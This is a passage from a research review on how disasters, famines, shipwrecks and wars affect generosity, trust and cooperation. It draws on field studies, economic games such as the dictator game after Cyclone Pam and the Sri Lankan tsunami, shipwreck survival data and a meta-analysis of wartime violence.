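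Dussaillant and Guzmán put more weight on trust. In a survey taken months before the earthquake, 55 per cent of people in Concepción's region distrusted others, compared with 42 per cent in a neighbouring region that was also devastated but where people stayed orderly. Low trust may have made people expect others to loot and so try to loot first. But the two regions differed in other ways too, and the contrast between a lawless Concepción and a peaceful rest of the country may be overstated, since mayors' offices reported supermarket looting in so many municipalities.

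### Why people expect disorder

Four days after Katrina, the *New York Post* ran the headline "Rape and Anarchy in New Orleans", and television networks reported snipers, rape gangs and widespread murder. News organisations later admitted that many of these stories were exaggerated or had little evidence behind them. *Disaster mythology* compared press reports from the first days with earlier disaster research and found that most of the looting stories seemed to be repeated second-hand accounts. *Metaphors Matter* also concluded that the media had greatly exaggerated the amount and seriousness of the looting.

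Some reports were wrong about what people were doing. The owners of a New Orleans pharmacy asked federal emergency staff to look after its medicines, but according to one official, the coverage made it look as if the staff were looting it.

First-hand experience does not always correct these beliefs. Auf der Heide notes that people who saw no disorder in their own town may credit its unusual courage or the police, and go on expecting disorder elsewhere. Sometimes they are right to credit the police, so we can learn little from an orderly street full of soldiers about what would have happened without them. Survivors also often use the word "panic" for fear or for a sensible decision to run, which adds to the confusion.

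Officials share many of these expectations, and acting on them can do harm. After Katrina, drivers carrying vital supplies refused to enter New Orleans without a military escort, according to *Do You Know What It Means to Myth New Orleans?*. One evacuee told Barsky and colleagues that he refused to leave his flooded neighbourhood because he had heard about looting on the news, and police had to force him out. In other disasters, guards posted to keep looters out have turned away hospital staff. In each case, people gave or received less help because of what they believed about others, even if nobody had become less caring.

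Disaster researchers can overcorrect too. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), Quarantelli still listed antisocial looting among the widely held but incorrect beliefs about disasters. That is well supported for the typical disaster, but calling looting a myth makes it easy to dismiss the cases in which it happened, which are important for understanding what people do when they run out of food.

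### Why people help

Fritz thought that survivors drew together because they had shared danger and loss. The social psychologist John Drury and his colleagues have a similar explanation based on group identity. They argue that a disaster leads people who had seen themselves as separate individuals to see themselves as one group with a common fate, so they help strangers much as they would normally help members of their own group.

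Drury and colleagues studied survivors of the 2010 Chile earthquake (cited in Weisel and Zultan, 2021, *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*). Survivors who identified with one another, and those who saw others giving support, were more likely to give support themselves. The survivors reported all this after the event, so helping may also have created the sense of belonging.

Weisel and Zultan's laboratory experiments provide stronger evidence about cause. Each player could keep some money or contribute it to help the rest of the group. In some games, contributing also took money from a rival group. The researchers kept the payoffs the same but described the rivalry as a threat either to the group or to each individual. With the group description, 55 per cent of the more cooperative players contributed, compared with 33 per cent when there was no rival group. With the individual description,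 having rivals cut contributions from 61 to 31 per cent.

Since the payoffs did not change, differences in wealth or need cannot explain this result. It suggests that danger makes people more generous if they see it as a threat to their group and less generous if they see it as a threat to themselves. However, the increase in generosity was small when the researchers included all players. It also may not carry over to floods, because another experiment that Weisel and Zultan cite found more cooperation when an outside threat came from people than when it did not.

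Charitable giving shows a similar split. Donations across the United States have tended to rise after mass shootings but to fall in the places where the shootings happened. A shooting doesn't destroy many people's savings, so lost wealth probably doesn't explain the local fall. The evidence from natural disasters is harder to interpret. Local companies gave more to charity after small disasters and less after major ones, perhaps because major ones had cost them more. After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, people from the devastated areas gave more money and time than people from elsewhere, according to a study that Van Brown and Vollman cite. If personal danger always made people withdraw, we would expect them to have given less.

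If the shared-identity account is right, it's unclear whether values have changed. A man who has always looked after "his own people" and now counts the whole street among them may hold the same value as before and apply it more widely. But in the giving model, the weight w he places on the stranger next door has gone up. An observer would need to see how he treats people outside the street to know whether he has become more generous in general or only towards his neighbours.

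Disasters also make need visible. In the giving model, a person gives more when her neighbour has less, and a collapsed house is easy to see. But people often respond to news of a disaster without knowing what anyone needs. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, donors gave more than 2,100 units of blood, and doctors used 249 units for the victims, along with smaller amounts of blood products. After an air crash in Kenner, Louisiana, in 1982, 42 doctors and 100 nurses turned up to treat four injured survivors. The donors and medical staff may have overestimated the need, or may have wanted to take part whether or not it made a difference.

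A simpler explanation is that people have more time. Schools and many businesses close after a disaster, which frees their staff and students to help. More than 2.8 million adults volunteered after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, and many of them would presumably have been at work in an ordinary week. If so, helping rose partly because people had to give up less to do it. A good test would compare people whose workplaces closed with similar people whose workplaces stayed open.

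The people who help in a crisis may be those who helped before it. Van Brown and Vollman surveyed 183 American students in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those who recalled more altruistic acts from before the pandemic also reported helping more during it. Crises may therefore draw on existing concern for others more than they create it, but the evidence is weak because the students described their earlier behaviour from memory and the survey counted staying at home as help.

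### How long the help lasts

The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris found that support after a disaster tends to mobilise at first, as people share supplies and protect each other, then deteriorate as resources prove inadequate and people become disappointed. Dussaillant and Guzmán cite estimates that solidarity may last up to nine months after a traumatic event. A study of the 2007 massacre at Virginia Tech, an American university, found that it lasted 5 to 13 months, depending on the activity.

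The decline has several possible causes. People may run out of things to share, or grow tired. Weisel and Zultan suggest that the danger comes to feel personal, as families stop thinking about the town's losses and start to worry about their own. Aid and insurance money also arrive, giving people more to fight over. Quarantelli found that false damage claims, illegal collection of relief supplies and dishonest repair contracts sometimes occur on a large scale during recovery, even after an emergency with almost no crime. The cause of the disaster may matter too, since long-running chemical contamination seems to divide communities more than storms do.

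Bowles's test, described earlier, is whether behaviour returns to normal once the situation does. A return to normal behaviour would suggest that disasters change behaviour without changing values for good. The two phases do not clearly show this, because help often declines while families are still living in damaged houses, before the situation has returned to normal. The early surge could also hide a lasting change in either direction.

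Dussaillant and Guzmán found that the earthquake in Chile increased trust and that this effect grew over time, but was smaller where trust had been very low. In Concepción's region, 36.9 per cent of people said they had dealt with their difficulties together with neighbours or others close by, compared with 9.5 per cent around Santiago. So the area with the worst looting also had a lot of cooperation, some of it in the neighbourhood patrols that residents formed to keep looters away.

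The longest follow-up here comes from Japan. In *Heterogenous effects of the Great East Japan earthquake on prosociality*, Sawada, Ashida and Iwasaki (2023) studied two communities in 2016, more than five years after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. They compared the number of New Year's cards sent by people whose homes had suffered different levels of officially certified damage. In Japan, these cards are an important way of keeping up ties with friends, relatives and colleagues.

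In the city of Iwanuma, where everyone surveyed was 65 or older, each step up a five-point damage scale was associated with about five fewer cards, or 14 per cent of the average. In the town of Futaba, which residents had to leave after the Fukushima nuclear accident, each step up a four-point scale was associated with nearly nine fewer cards among people aged 65 and over, but about seven more among younger people.

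Sawada and colleagues explain this by combining two motives. Losing a home makes giving to others harder, so people who give out of altruism give less. But it also makes people more dependent on long-term relationships, particularly at work, which gives them a reason to invest in those relationships. Most of the older people had retired, and they had fewer years in which to benefit. Consistent with this explanation, damage was associated with more cards among younger people in Futaba who had jobs. If the explanation is right, the younger survivors had more reason to keep their friends and colleagues close, but had not become kinder. In both age groups, people with more damage had lower general trust in others.

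This study is stronger than most disaster research in one respect, because a survey in Iwanuma had asked about trust in 2010, before the earthquake. People whose homes were later badly damaged had been no less trusting than the rest, so the damage is more likely to have caused the later differences. But nobody had counted the cards people sent before the earthquake, and only about 17 per cent of those contacted in Futaba replied. Older people who lost their homes may also have lost addresses, or friends to write to, without caring less about anyone. Most of Futaba was also still under an evacuation order, so its residents were far from returning to normal life.

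### How much scarcity these disasters involved

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, noted that researchers had done most of their hundreds of field studies in the United States. In a later paper, he limited his claim that looting is rare to "Western type societies". He also excluded catastrophes, which overwhelm far more than one community, as different in kind from ordinary disasters. Tangshan and Wenchuan suggest that mutual help is not peculiar to the West, but two earthquakes in China are too few to represent the rest of the world.

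A larger problem with this evidence is that many of these disasters caused little scarcity, at least of food. When a tornado hit Waco, Texas, in 1953, so much food arrived from across the state that officials had to dispose of thousands of donated sandwiches before they became unsafe to eat. Quarantelli himself observed that people give away far more after a disaster than anyone could loot. The survivors had suffered a shock and some had lost their homes, but few had to choose between feeding their own children and feeding a neighbour's.

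People in New Orleans and Concepción came closer to that choice, because for several days they had trouble buying food or water and little help arrived. Shortage alone cannot explain the looting, since other badly damaged parts of Chile stayed orderly. Still, the evidence of cooperation is strongest for brief emergencies in which people could expect relief, which made sharing less risky.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 is a partial exception. It killed more than half a million Americans by a conservative estimate, and nobody could expect outsiders to end it quickly. Auf der Heide recounts that volunteers nevertheless brought food to sick families and drove doctors to see them, knowing that they might catch the disease. These volunteers gave their time and risked their lives, but most of them presumably still had enough to eat, unlike helpers in a long famine.

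## Famine, siege and shipwreck in the historical record

In a long famine, a family that gives away food may lose a child as a result, and may have no reason to expect relief. Long famines provide the strongest case for the view that hardship breaks down social life. Its supporters can accept everything sociologists found after floods and tornadoes, because helping others in those disasters required little sacrifice, since the emergency was short and outsiders were sending food. They hold that people look after one another while they can do so without serious harm to themselves, and that what they do when they can't shows how much they ever cared. The economist Benno Torgler, quoted in HeraldNet's *Women and children first?*, said he studied extreme situations because in them "people will reveal their true preferences".

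Historical evidence supports the view that people put their own needs first when resources are scarce. The anthropologists Thomas, Paine and Brenton call a turn from social to individual needs "a pervasive pattern" across very different societies that run short of food. In most of the shipwrecks that economists have studied, women were less likely than men to survive, even though men were supposed to save them first.

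### The stages of a famine

In *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), the anthropologist Robert Dirks divided responses to famine into three stages: alarm, resistance and exhaustion. He took the terms from Hans Selye's theory of how the body reacts to prolonged stress. Thomas and colleagues combined his literature review with an earlier one by Laughlin and Brady.

At first, people work harder, try new sources of food and send relatives away to earn wages. They share more than usual, and families revive ties with people they had lost touch with. Riots and rebellions mostly happen at this stage, while people still have the strength for them.

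If the shortage continues, sharing shrinks to close relatives or the household. People hide their stores, claim to have run out and call in old debts. They stop sharing with the poor, the elderly and the chronically ill, and theft and violence increase.

In the last stage, even families stop cooperating. People keep food from their own households, and some abandon or sell their children. Young people form gangs to forage or rob, while others stay still to save energy. Yet some sharing often persists.

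This sequence is a composite of reports on many famines, fitted to a scheme devised to describe the body. Support for the early rise in sharing is fairly thin, because Thomas and colleagues cite only Laughlin and Brady's review and one other work for it. Observers who arrive when a famine is severe also can't see how much people shared at the start.

Even if the sequence is right, the first two stages don't require any change in values. In the giving model, the woman's gift rose from 2 to 8 when she and her neighbour each lost 10. If her income then falls to 80, 60 and 50, she gives 6, 2 and nothing. She cares about her neighbour just as much throughout. The model doesn't cover theft or the abandonment of children. But parents who can feed only two of their three children face a choice they never had to make in better years, so their earlier behaviour can't show whether their values have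 changed.

A second criticism is that the stages describe a community as if everyone were equally hungry. Thomas and colleagues quote research on Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria, where the poor sold livestock, pledged their farms and borrowed grain at usurious rates during food shortages. Their wealthy neighbours made those loans and bought the animals and land cheaply. A lack of means can't explain why the wealthy acted this way. Their values needn't have changed either, since they may have driven equally hard bargains in good years, when they had fewer chances to.

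It is also unclear whether famine weakens solidarity or results from its failure. Walker, studying responses to famine in India, found that traditional societies trace famine to a failure of kinship and village support. If they are right, people go hungry partly because solidarity has already failed. Cash crops and wage labour, for instance, may have weakened older obligations to feed the poor long before a drought. An observer who found little sharing during the famine would then be wrong to blame hunger alone.

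### Both extremes at once

The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who had lived through revolution and famine in Russia, argued in *Man and Society in Calamity* (1942) that calamity makes some people more brutal and others more self-sacrificing. If he was right, an account of the typical household leaves out much of what happens, and average behaviour could stay the same while individuals changed a great deal.

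The siege of Leningrad, from September 1941 to January 1944, shows how hard this is to check. Hundreds of thousands of civilians died, most of them from hunger. By the end of 1942, Soviet police had arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism, or about one in every thousand of the more than two million people living in the city when the siege began. Police don't count the people who give part of their bread ration to a neighbour, so official records cover one of Sorokin's extremes much better than the other.

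His claim is also hard to refute, because any large disaster will produce some cruelty and some heroism. To test it, researchers would need to know how the same people behaved before the disaster, and whether fewer of them fell between those extremes during it. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether the disaster had made people brutal or they already were.

### The Ik of Uganda

Colin Turnbull's *The Mountain People* (1972) is the most famous portrait of a people in the last stage of famine. Turnbull, an anthropologist, worked among the Ik in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda between 1964 and 1967. In the book, he called them "the loveless people". He reported that young children were left to starve and that people snatched food from the elderly, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. Turnbull believed that scarcity had given the Ik a culture of selfishness. He found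 it so repugnant that he proposed rounding them up and scattering them across Uganda in groups of about ten, so that the culture would die out.

Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, argue that Colin Turnbull mistook the effects of starvation for Ik culture. Drought and famine struck in 1965 and 1966, and several of the children and old people he knew died. They compare the Ik with the Irish, some of whom ate human flesh during the famine of the 1840s, though nobody concludes that Irish culture is cannibalistic.

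Later visitors to the Ik saw very different behaviour. The linguist Bernd Heine, who did fieldwork there in February and March 1983, wrote that he sometimes thought he was dealing with "an entirely different people". Cathryn Townsend, who worked there in 2016 and returned in the next two years, saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money throughout the year. The community had also taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik.

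The Ik told Townsend that it is customary to share more in the yearly hungry season. One man explained that someone who kept his whole granary for himself would run out anyway, and then nobody would share with him. Their sharing is partly self-interest. According to Anthropology News, a needy person you keep going today can help you later.

Townsend and colleagues also ran dictator games with 120 Ik adults in 18 villages. Each received 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, to divide with an anonymous member of the community. The 30 people who played the plain version gave away 23.3 per cent. Another 30, who were told that the recipient was in need, gave 27.8 per cent (corrected from 25.3 in Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2021). A third group first answered questions about whether earth spirits punish people who don't share. A fourth group answered the same questions and was also told that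 the recipient was in need, and it was the only group that gave significantly more than the first.

The researchers compared the plain version with 17 earlier studies in other societies, where people gave 35.4 per cent on average. From the spread of those results, they calculated that the average in a new study should fall between 18.9 and 51.9 per cent. The Ik average fell within that range, but the range is so wide that a society could give little more than half the overall average and still count as normal. Across the four versions combined, the most common choice was to give nothing.

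Low giving in the game doesn't mean that the Ik are selfish in daily life. They have little cash, need it for things like medical treatment, and associate money with trade and food with sharing. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa also give relatively little in dictator games but share constantly at home. Townsend's observations in the villages are therefore better evidence than the games. But villagers may be unusually generous in front of a guest, and she was working for a project on human generosity. Turnbull's disgust probably affected what he noticed too.

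By Bowles's test of whether behaviour returns to normal, the Ik are good evidence against a lasting change in values. But the players' average age was 34, so most of them were born after the famine Turnbull saw. Ik society may have recovered even if the people who starved in 1966 never did. Heine's visit helps address this because it came only two years after another famine and a cholera epidemic. If he was right, the Ik either recovered quickly or had never become as selfish as Turnbull thought.

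None of this rules out a temporary change in values. Townsend and colleagues suggest that starving people had lost the physical capacity to cooperate. That is plausible for someone close to death, but less so for someone strong enough to take food from an old man. Nobody measured how much the Ik shared before the famine, so it's impossible to say how far sharing fell.

### The Titanic, the Lusitania and other wrecks

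Shipwrecks leave better records in one respect, because passenger and crew lists include the dead. Bruno Frey, David Savage and Torgler used such lists in 2010 to compare two British liners. The Titanic hit an iceberg in 1912 and sank in 160 minutes. A German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania in 1915, and the ship sank in less than 20 minutes. The two ships carried similar numbers and types of passengers, and Torgler told Science News that this made the comparison "similar to a field experiment". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, both captains ordered priority for women and children.

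On the Titanic, women were far more likely to survive than men. On the Lusitania, they had no such advantage, and people aged 16 to 35 survived most often. The researchers concluded that time explained the difference, because people act on instinct when a ship sinks fast but have time to remember and follow social norms when it sinks slowly. Of the five reasons, this would be a change in how people choose under pressure. Different values are an unlikely explanation, since the passengers on the two ships were so alike.

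But two ships can differ in many ways besides speed. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, compiled records of 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. The table gives survival rates from their longer working paper, *Every man for himself* (2012). The right-hand column excludes the Titanic and the Lusitania.

| | Titanic | 16 other wrecks |
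|---|---|---|
| Male passengers | 17% | 37% |
| Female passengers | 75% | 27% |
| Children | 51% | 15% (nine wrecks) |
| Crew | 24% | 61% |
| Captains | 0 of 1 | 7 of 16 |

Elinder and Erixson found that women in the 16 wrecks survived at about half the rate of men on the same ship. Among all 18 disasters, women had a clear disadvantage in 11 and a clear advantage in only two, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, which sank off South Africa in 1852. The crew, whose duty was to get passengers off safely, did clearly better than passengers in nine disasters, and there was no clear difference in the other nine. Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" best describes behaviour in such situations.

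They also tested the time explanation. They counted a sinking as quick if it took less than 30 minutes for a ship carrying 686 people, with a longer cutoff for ships carrying more. Women's disadvantage was about the same in quick and slow sinkings. Their working paper used 30 minutes for every ship and got the same result. The Birkenhead, where women did best, sank quickly. The ferry Estonia took nearly an hour to sink in the Baltic in 1994, but only 5 per cent of the women survived, compared with 22 per cent of the men. Having time to act is evidently not enough to make people follow the norm.

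Elinder and Erixson give more credit to captains. In their fullest analysis, an order to save women and children first improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. Officers on the Titanic reportedly shot at men who disobeyed, so some of the men who stood back may have feared punishment. But the 9.6 points come from only three ships whose captains gave the order. Women survived at a much higher rate than men on the Birkenhead, which carried very few women, and at a lower rate than men on the other two ships.

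Survival is also an imperfect measure of how people treated each other. When the Estonia sank, the ship leaned so steeply and debris blocked so many corridors that only about 300 of the 989 people on board reached the open deck. A man on deck could not give his place to a woman trapped below. People over 50 hardly ever survived, which suggests that strength and speed mattered a great deal. Witnesses described people who risked their lives to pull others out of the water and into life rafts.

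Elinder and Erixson's choice of shipwrecks probably makes people look more selfish than they are. They started from an almanac's list of notable wrecks and excluded any in which fewer than 5 per cent of those on board died. This removes the most successful evacuations, in which people may have cooperated best. Survivors' testimony has a similar bias, because a man who gave up his seat in a lifeboat was less likely to live to describe it.

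Even if most men on these ships did save themselves first, their values probably did not change in the half hour before the ship sank. A man who cares a little about strangers will hold a door open for one but may refuse to drown for one, because he would lose so much more. Torgler's idea that extreme situations reveal true preferences depends on those preferences already existing. If he is right, shipwrecks show that most people's concern for strangers is limited, not that danger reduces it.

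## Economic games with survivors of disasters and wars

Records of famines and shipwrecks rarely show how the same people behaved beforehand. Vardy and Atkinson had that information for *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress*, because the same 164 people in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, played four versions of the dictator game before and after Cyclone Pam struck in 2015.

After the cyclone, people were generally less likely to make generous choices, whether the recipients belonged to their own group or another. They also favored their own group more when sharing between groups. The more property damage people had suffered, the less they gave. But people who had been exposed to others in distress gave more, both to their own group and to outsiders.

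These results compare each person with his or her earlier self, so lasting differences between generous and ungenerous people can't explain them. The main weakness is that no one unaffected by the cyclone played the games twice. Part of the overall fall could therefore have another cause, such as players getting used to the game and feeling less need to be polite. That is less likely to explain the effects of damage and distress, since everyone had played the same number of times.

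The giving model predicts both effects without a change in values, because losses leave people with less to spare and meeting people in distress reveals their need. The rise in parochialism is harder to explain this way. With fixed values, people should have shifted towards their own group only if they thought it was needier than other groups or more likely to repay them.

Weisel and Zultan interpret the Vanuatu results differently. They suggest that damage to your own house makes a disaster feel like a personal threat, while other people's suffering makes it feel like a threat to everyone. One way to separate the two accounts is to measure giving again once people have rebuilt, since it should recover if they gave less only because they were short of money.

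### Studies that began after the disaster

Most researchers have had to start after the disaster and compare people it hit with people it missed or hit less hard. The table lists several of these studies. Becchetti, Castriota and Conzo (2017) carried out the Sri Lankan study, and their paper, *Disaster, Aid and Preferences*, is the source for the descriptions of the Honduran, Thai and Chilean studies. The Chinese study is a partial exception because it also had results from before the earthquake.

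| Disaster and delay | Players | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Mitch, Honduras, 1998 | Survivors | Communities with more or less rainfall | Moderate shocks raised cooperation and extreme ones lowered it |
| Tsunami, Sri Lanka, after 7 years | 382 clients of a microfinance lender | Undamaged clients in the same places | Victims gave less and expected less |
| Tsunami, Thailand, after about 5 years | Villagers | Villages that differed in exposure | Victims were more trusting and slightly more trustworthy |
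| Earthquake, Chile, within 2 years | Residents of affected areas | Residents of unaffected areas | Victims were less trustworthy |
| Typhoon Haiyan, Philippines, after 3 years | 378 villagers | Villagers whom researchers did not remind of the typhoon | Reminders increased giving |
| Two earthquakes, Italy, after 1 to 3 years | Residents of seven municipalities | Places outside the official disaster zones | Contributions varied with damage |
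| Earthquake, China, after 1 month and 3 years | Children aged six and nine | Similar children tested before the earthquake | Nine-year-olds gave more and six-year-olds less, but only at first |

"Trustworthy" here means returning more money to a partner in the trust game.

Researchers also played two cooperation games with Hurricane Katrina evacuees living in shelters in Houston. Becchetti and his co-authors describe the result as increased cooperation, whereas *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* says only that cooperation remained substantial. The second description is safer because nobody had tested the evacuees before the storm.

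### Sri Lanka seven years later

The Sri Lankan study comes closest to testing whether giving recovers once people have rebuilt. The December 2004 tsunami killed more than 35,000 people in Sri Lanka and damaged or destroyed 88,500 houses. How far the water came depended on the shape of the land and the obstacles in its path, so it wrecked some houses and spared others nearby.

In late 2011, the researchers randomly selected 382 clients of one microfinance lender in three places on the south coast. Of these, 207 had suffered some damage and 175 had not. Some played the dictator game as givers, dividing 900 rupees (about €5.74) with another player from the village. The others guessed how much their partner had sent, and earned 50 rupees if they were right.

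Victims gave less than non-victims and also expected to receive less. Poverty alone probably doesn't explain this, because aid and cheap loans had narrowed or closed the economic gap between the two groups by 2007. By Bowles's test, this looks like a changed preference, because victims still gave less after their circumstances had largely returned to normal.

Their circumstances may still have differed in a way that is hard to see. People who have lost everything may save more in case it happens again, and so feel that they have less to spare. The victims also expected others to give little, which may have made them feel free to do the same. And without results from before the tsunami, we can't be sure that people who lived in the water's path had ever been as generous as their neighbours.

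Among people with many kinds of damage, receiving a lot of help seemed to offset the loss of generosity, although the effect was clearer in what they expected from others than in what they gave. An earlier version of the paper, *Calamity, Aid and Indirect Reciprocity* (2012), reported that victims with damaged houses or injuries gave more, and had received more help, than victims who had lost only business assets.

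The researchers think these people were passing on the kindness strangers had shown them. They also suggest that people who have seen aid arrive once may expect it to come again and feel less need to save. The game results fit both explanations, so they don't show whether aid changed how people felt about others or only what they expected to need.

### Children in Sichuan

In 2008, a team led by the psychologists Kang Lee and Jean Decety was studying how generosity develops in Chinese children. About a month after the team collected its first results, an earthquake killed almost 70,000 people in Sichuan province. The Association for Psychological Science's *Unshakable Humanity* describes what the team did next.

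*Experiencing a Natural Disaster Alters Children's Altruistic Giving* compares how many stickers six- and nine-year-olds gave away before and after an earthquake. Each child chose some stickers to keep and could then give any of them to an anonymous classmate who had none. The children put their gifts in a sealed envelope so that nobody seemed to be watching. Before the earthquake, the two age groups gave similar amounts. One month after it, nine-year-olds gave more than nine-year-olds had before, and six-year-olds gave less. Children who showed more empathy also gave more.

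Three years later, giving had returned to its earlier level at both ages. Yet three quarters of the children in this later group were still homeless, and many of their parents were out of work. If shortage had caused the early changes, they should have lasted about as long as the shortage. The children seem instead to have been reacting to the earthquake itself.

The researchers could not find many of the original children, so they tested different ones each time. The nine-year-olds tested in 2011 had been about six when the earthquake struck, and six-year-olds had become less generous after it. They gave as much as nine-year-olds had before the earthquake, so its effect on the youngest children was probably temporary. It is unclear how far this applies to adults, since six-year-olds are only beginning to share much with anyone.

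### Reminding people of a typhoon

The Haiyan study is the only one in the table that used random assignment. In 2016, researchers visited 14 villages in the Philippines that had been in the typhoon's path. More than 80 per cent of the players said the storm had damaged their houses, and 94 per cent had needed outside help.

People played in groups of three, each starting with 200 pesos, about $4. A lottery would take all the money from one of the three. Before the draw, each player decided how much to give to whichever of the others lost, up to 70 pesos. They played once, spent about five minutes talking with a research assistant, and then played again. The researchers randomly assigned each group to talk about what they had done that day, how people had supported one another after Haiyan, or conflicts such as disputes over relief supplies.

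Talking about Haiyan made people give more to players they could not identify, even when they talked about conflicts. It did not make them favour their friends more or make them more willing to pay to destroy another person's money, which almost nobody did on a large scale. The same researchers found that videos about rising seas increased giving in the Solomon Islands, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

The five-minute conversation probably reminded the villagers how it feels to lose everything by chance, as someone was about to in the lottery. It cannot have changed what they owned, and it is unlikely to have changed their lasting values. The experiment can't show whether the typhoon itself had made them more generous, because all of them had lived through it.

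If a short conversation about a disaster increases giving, asking victims about their losses just before a game could make them look more generous than they usually are. The Sri Lankan team avoided this by getting damage information from loan officers in advance and asking their own questions about the tsunami only after the game.

### Damage, aid and official zones

Earthquakes struck the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna in 2012, killing 27 people, and central Italy, including Marche, in 2016, killing 299. In *Understanding post disaster prosociality*, Pancotto, Giardini and Righi (2024) compared three municipalities inside the official disaster zones with four outside them. They asked whether people's behaviour depended more on the damage they had suffered or on their ties to their community. In the public goods game, contributions were related to damage but not to community ties.

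This is mild evidence against the idea that a shared identity explains cooperation after disasters, at least a year or more later. The comparison between places inside and outside the zones is less clear because the Italian government gives reconstruction money only to those inside, so any difference could come from the earthquake or from the aid. The places inside the zones were also smaller and, in Marche, more mountainous.

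Hoenow, Karki and Burger (2025), in *Environmental attitudes and prosociality following a natural disaster*, studied the 2021 floods in Germany. They found only limited differences between people in flooded and unflooded areas in past donations to charity and in a dictator game played for real money. Within flooded areas, however, it mattered whether a person's own household had suffered damage. An average for a whole area can therefore hide differences among its residents. In Vanuatu, too, personal losses and exposure to distress had opposite effects on giving, so comparing islands only by whether the cyclone had hit them would have shown just the net effect.

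### Surveys across many countries

Games with a few hundred people can't show whether a result is typical. *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues, 2024) uses survey data from 64 countries, collected with measures that earlier researchers had checked against behaviour in experiments. On average, people recently exposed to a natural disaster were less prosocial, less patient and less willing to take risks.

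These effects were strongest where people had the least protection, such as in countries with few resources and weak safety nets, or after shocks that are hard to prepare for. They were also stronger in places with looser social norms. People with recent exposure trusted others less, but those with more exposure over a lifetime may trust others more and be more willing to return favours. People in places that often flood may learn that they need each other, or such places may differ in other ways, such as having more farmers who have always depended on their neighbours.

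*Collective Shocks and Social Preferences* (Walsh, Kustov and Flores Martinez, 2025) made a similar comparison between regions within countries. Natural disasters reduced some social preferences in the short term, but these later returned to their usual level. Armed conflicts and economic downturns had no systematic effect. The paper describes this analysis as preliminary, but the short-term change was in the same direction as in the 64-country study, and comparing regions is safer than comparing countries, which differ in many other ways.

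Surveys and field teams measure different things, which may explain why both results seem to conflict with the observations of sociologists who saw neighbours rescuing and feeding one another after floods and tornadoes. Survey questions about altruism usually concern people in general, such as "How often do you give money charitably, without expecting anything in return?" In Iwanuma, Japan, Sawada and colleagues asked older residents to imagine sharing 5,000 yen (about $45) with an anonymous person from their community. On average, they said they would give 29 per cent. Nothing in the question indicated that this person needed the money, whereas neighbours who find a man trapped under a roof can see that he needs help.

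A recipient's need affects giving even in the laboratory. According to a review of 328 dictator game experiments cited by Becchetti and colleagues, about 36 per cent of players give nothing, but only 19 per cent do so when they know the recipient is deserving, for instance because he is poor. Someone who has just lived through a flood could give less to an anonymous stranger and more to a neighbour in trouble without being inconsistent.

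Studies of Typhoon Haiyan show how much results can depend on the choice of measure. In *Survivors' Solidarity and Attachment in the Immediate Aftermath of the Typhoon Haiyan*, Bartolucci and Magni (2017) questioned 288 people affected by the storm and found that people usually helped others, even strangers. Biener and Landmann, as described earlier, found lower reciprocity among villagers questioned after the storm, while the villagers on Panay gave more when they thought about the typhoon. All three findings could be correct. People may have helped in the emergency, become more guarded when asked about favours in general, and still sympathised with a fellow player who lost his money by chance.

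Reports of helping can be unreliable because people like to remember themselves as helpful. Surveys that follow the same people over time are better evidence. Okubo and Noy (2026), in *Bonding social capital, disaster experience, and post‐disaster giving in Japan*, used a panel of more than 7,000 people surveyed repeatedly since early 2020. After the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake, people who had been through earlier disasters were more likely to donate or help in other ways, such as buying products from Noto. Most of these helpers had presumably suffered no losses in that earthquake. Living through a disaster may therefore leave people more willing to help later victims, even if they have less to give just after it.

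### War and cooperation

Wars also destroy homes and leave people hungry, but they have human perpetrators. Early research suggested that they make survivors more cooperative. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 16 papers reporting surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People exposed to more violence tended to participate more in their communities and to behave more prosocially at the local level. The review also noted signs that the increase mainly benefited people's own groups, in which case it might do little for peace.

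Many more studies have appeared since. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, found 246 and obtained the original data for 172 of them, covering more than 50 countries. He re-analysed these data to put the results on a common scale, then averaged them. He also separately averaged the results of quasi-experimental studies, which use an event or rule that exposed some people to violence and spared similar people. This makes it easier to tell what the violence caused.

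| Outcome | All studies | Quasi-experimental studies |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.05 (p = 0.06) | Negative, not significant |
| Trust in people generally | About zero | About zero |
| Taking part in social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Hostility to wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distrust of or bias against wartime enemies, compared with own group | 0.06 | 0.02, not significant |
| Identification with own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
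| Trust in own group | 0.05 | 0.03 (p < 0.10) |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. An effect of 0.07 is small: people whose exposure to violence was one standard deviation higher scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on the outcome. If violence had reached half of a population, a randomly chosen person from the exposed half would be more hostile to the enemy than a randomly chosen person from the other half about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if violence made no difference.

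If violence had no effect on altruism, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about 6 times in 100 (p = 0.06). This is weak support for the optimistic view, and the quasi-experimental studies point slightly the other way. The evidence for an increase in group participation looks stronger, but Barceló found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results. After he corrected for this, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

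Memory may also have inflated some of the positive results. The effect on group participation was larger when people reported their own exposure to violence than when researchers took it from records. People who go to village meetings may hear and talk more about the war, and so be more likely to report that they suffered in it. This problem did not affect the findings about enemies.

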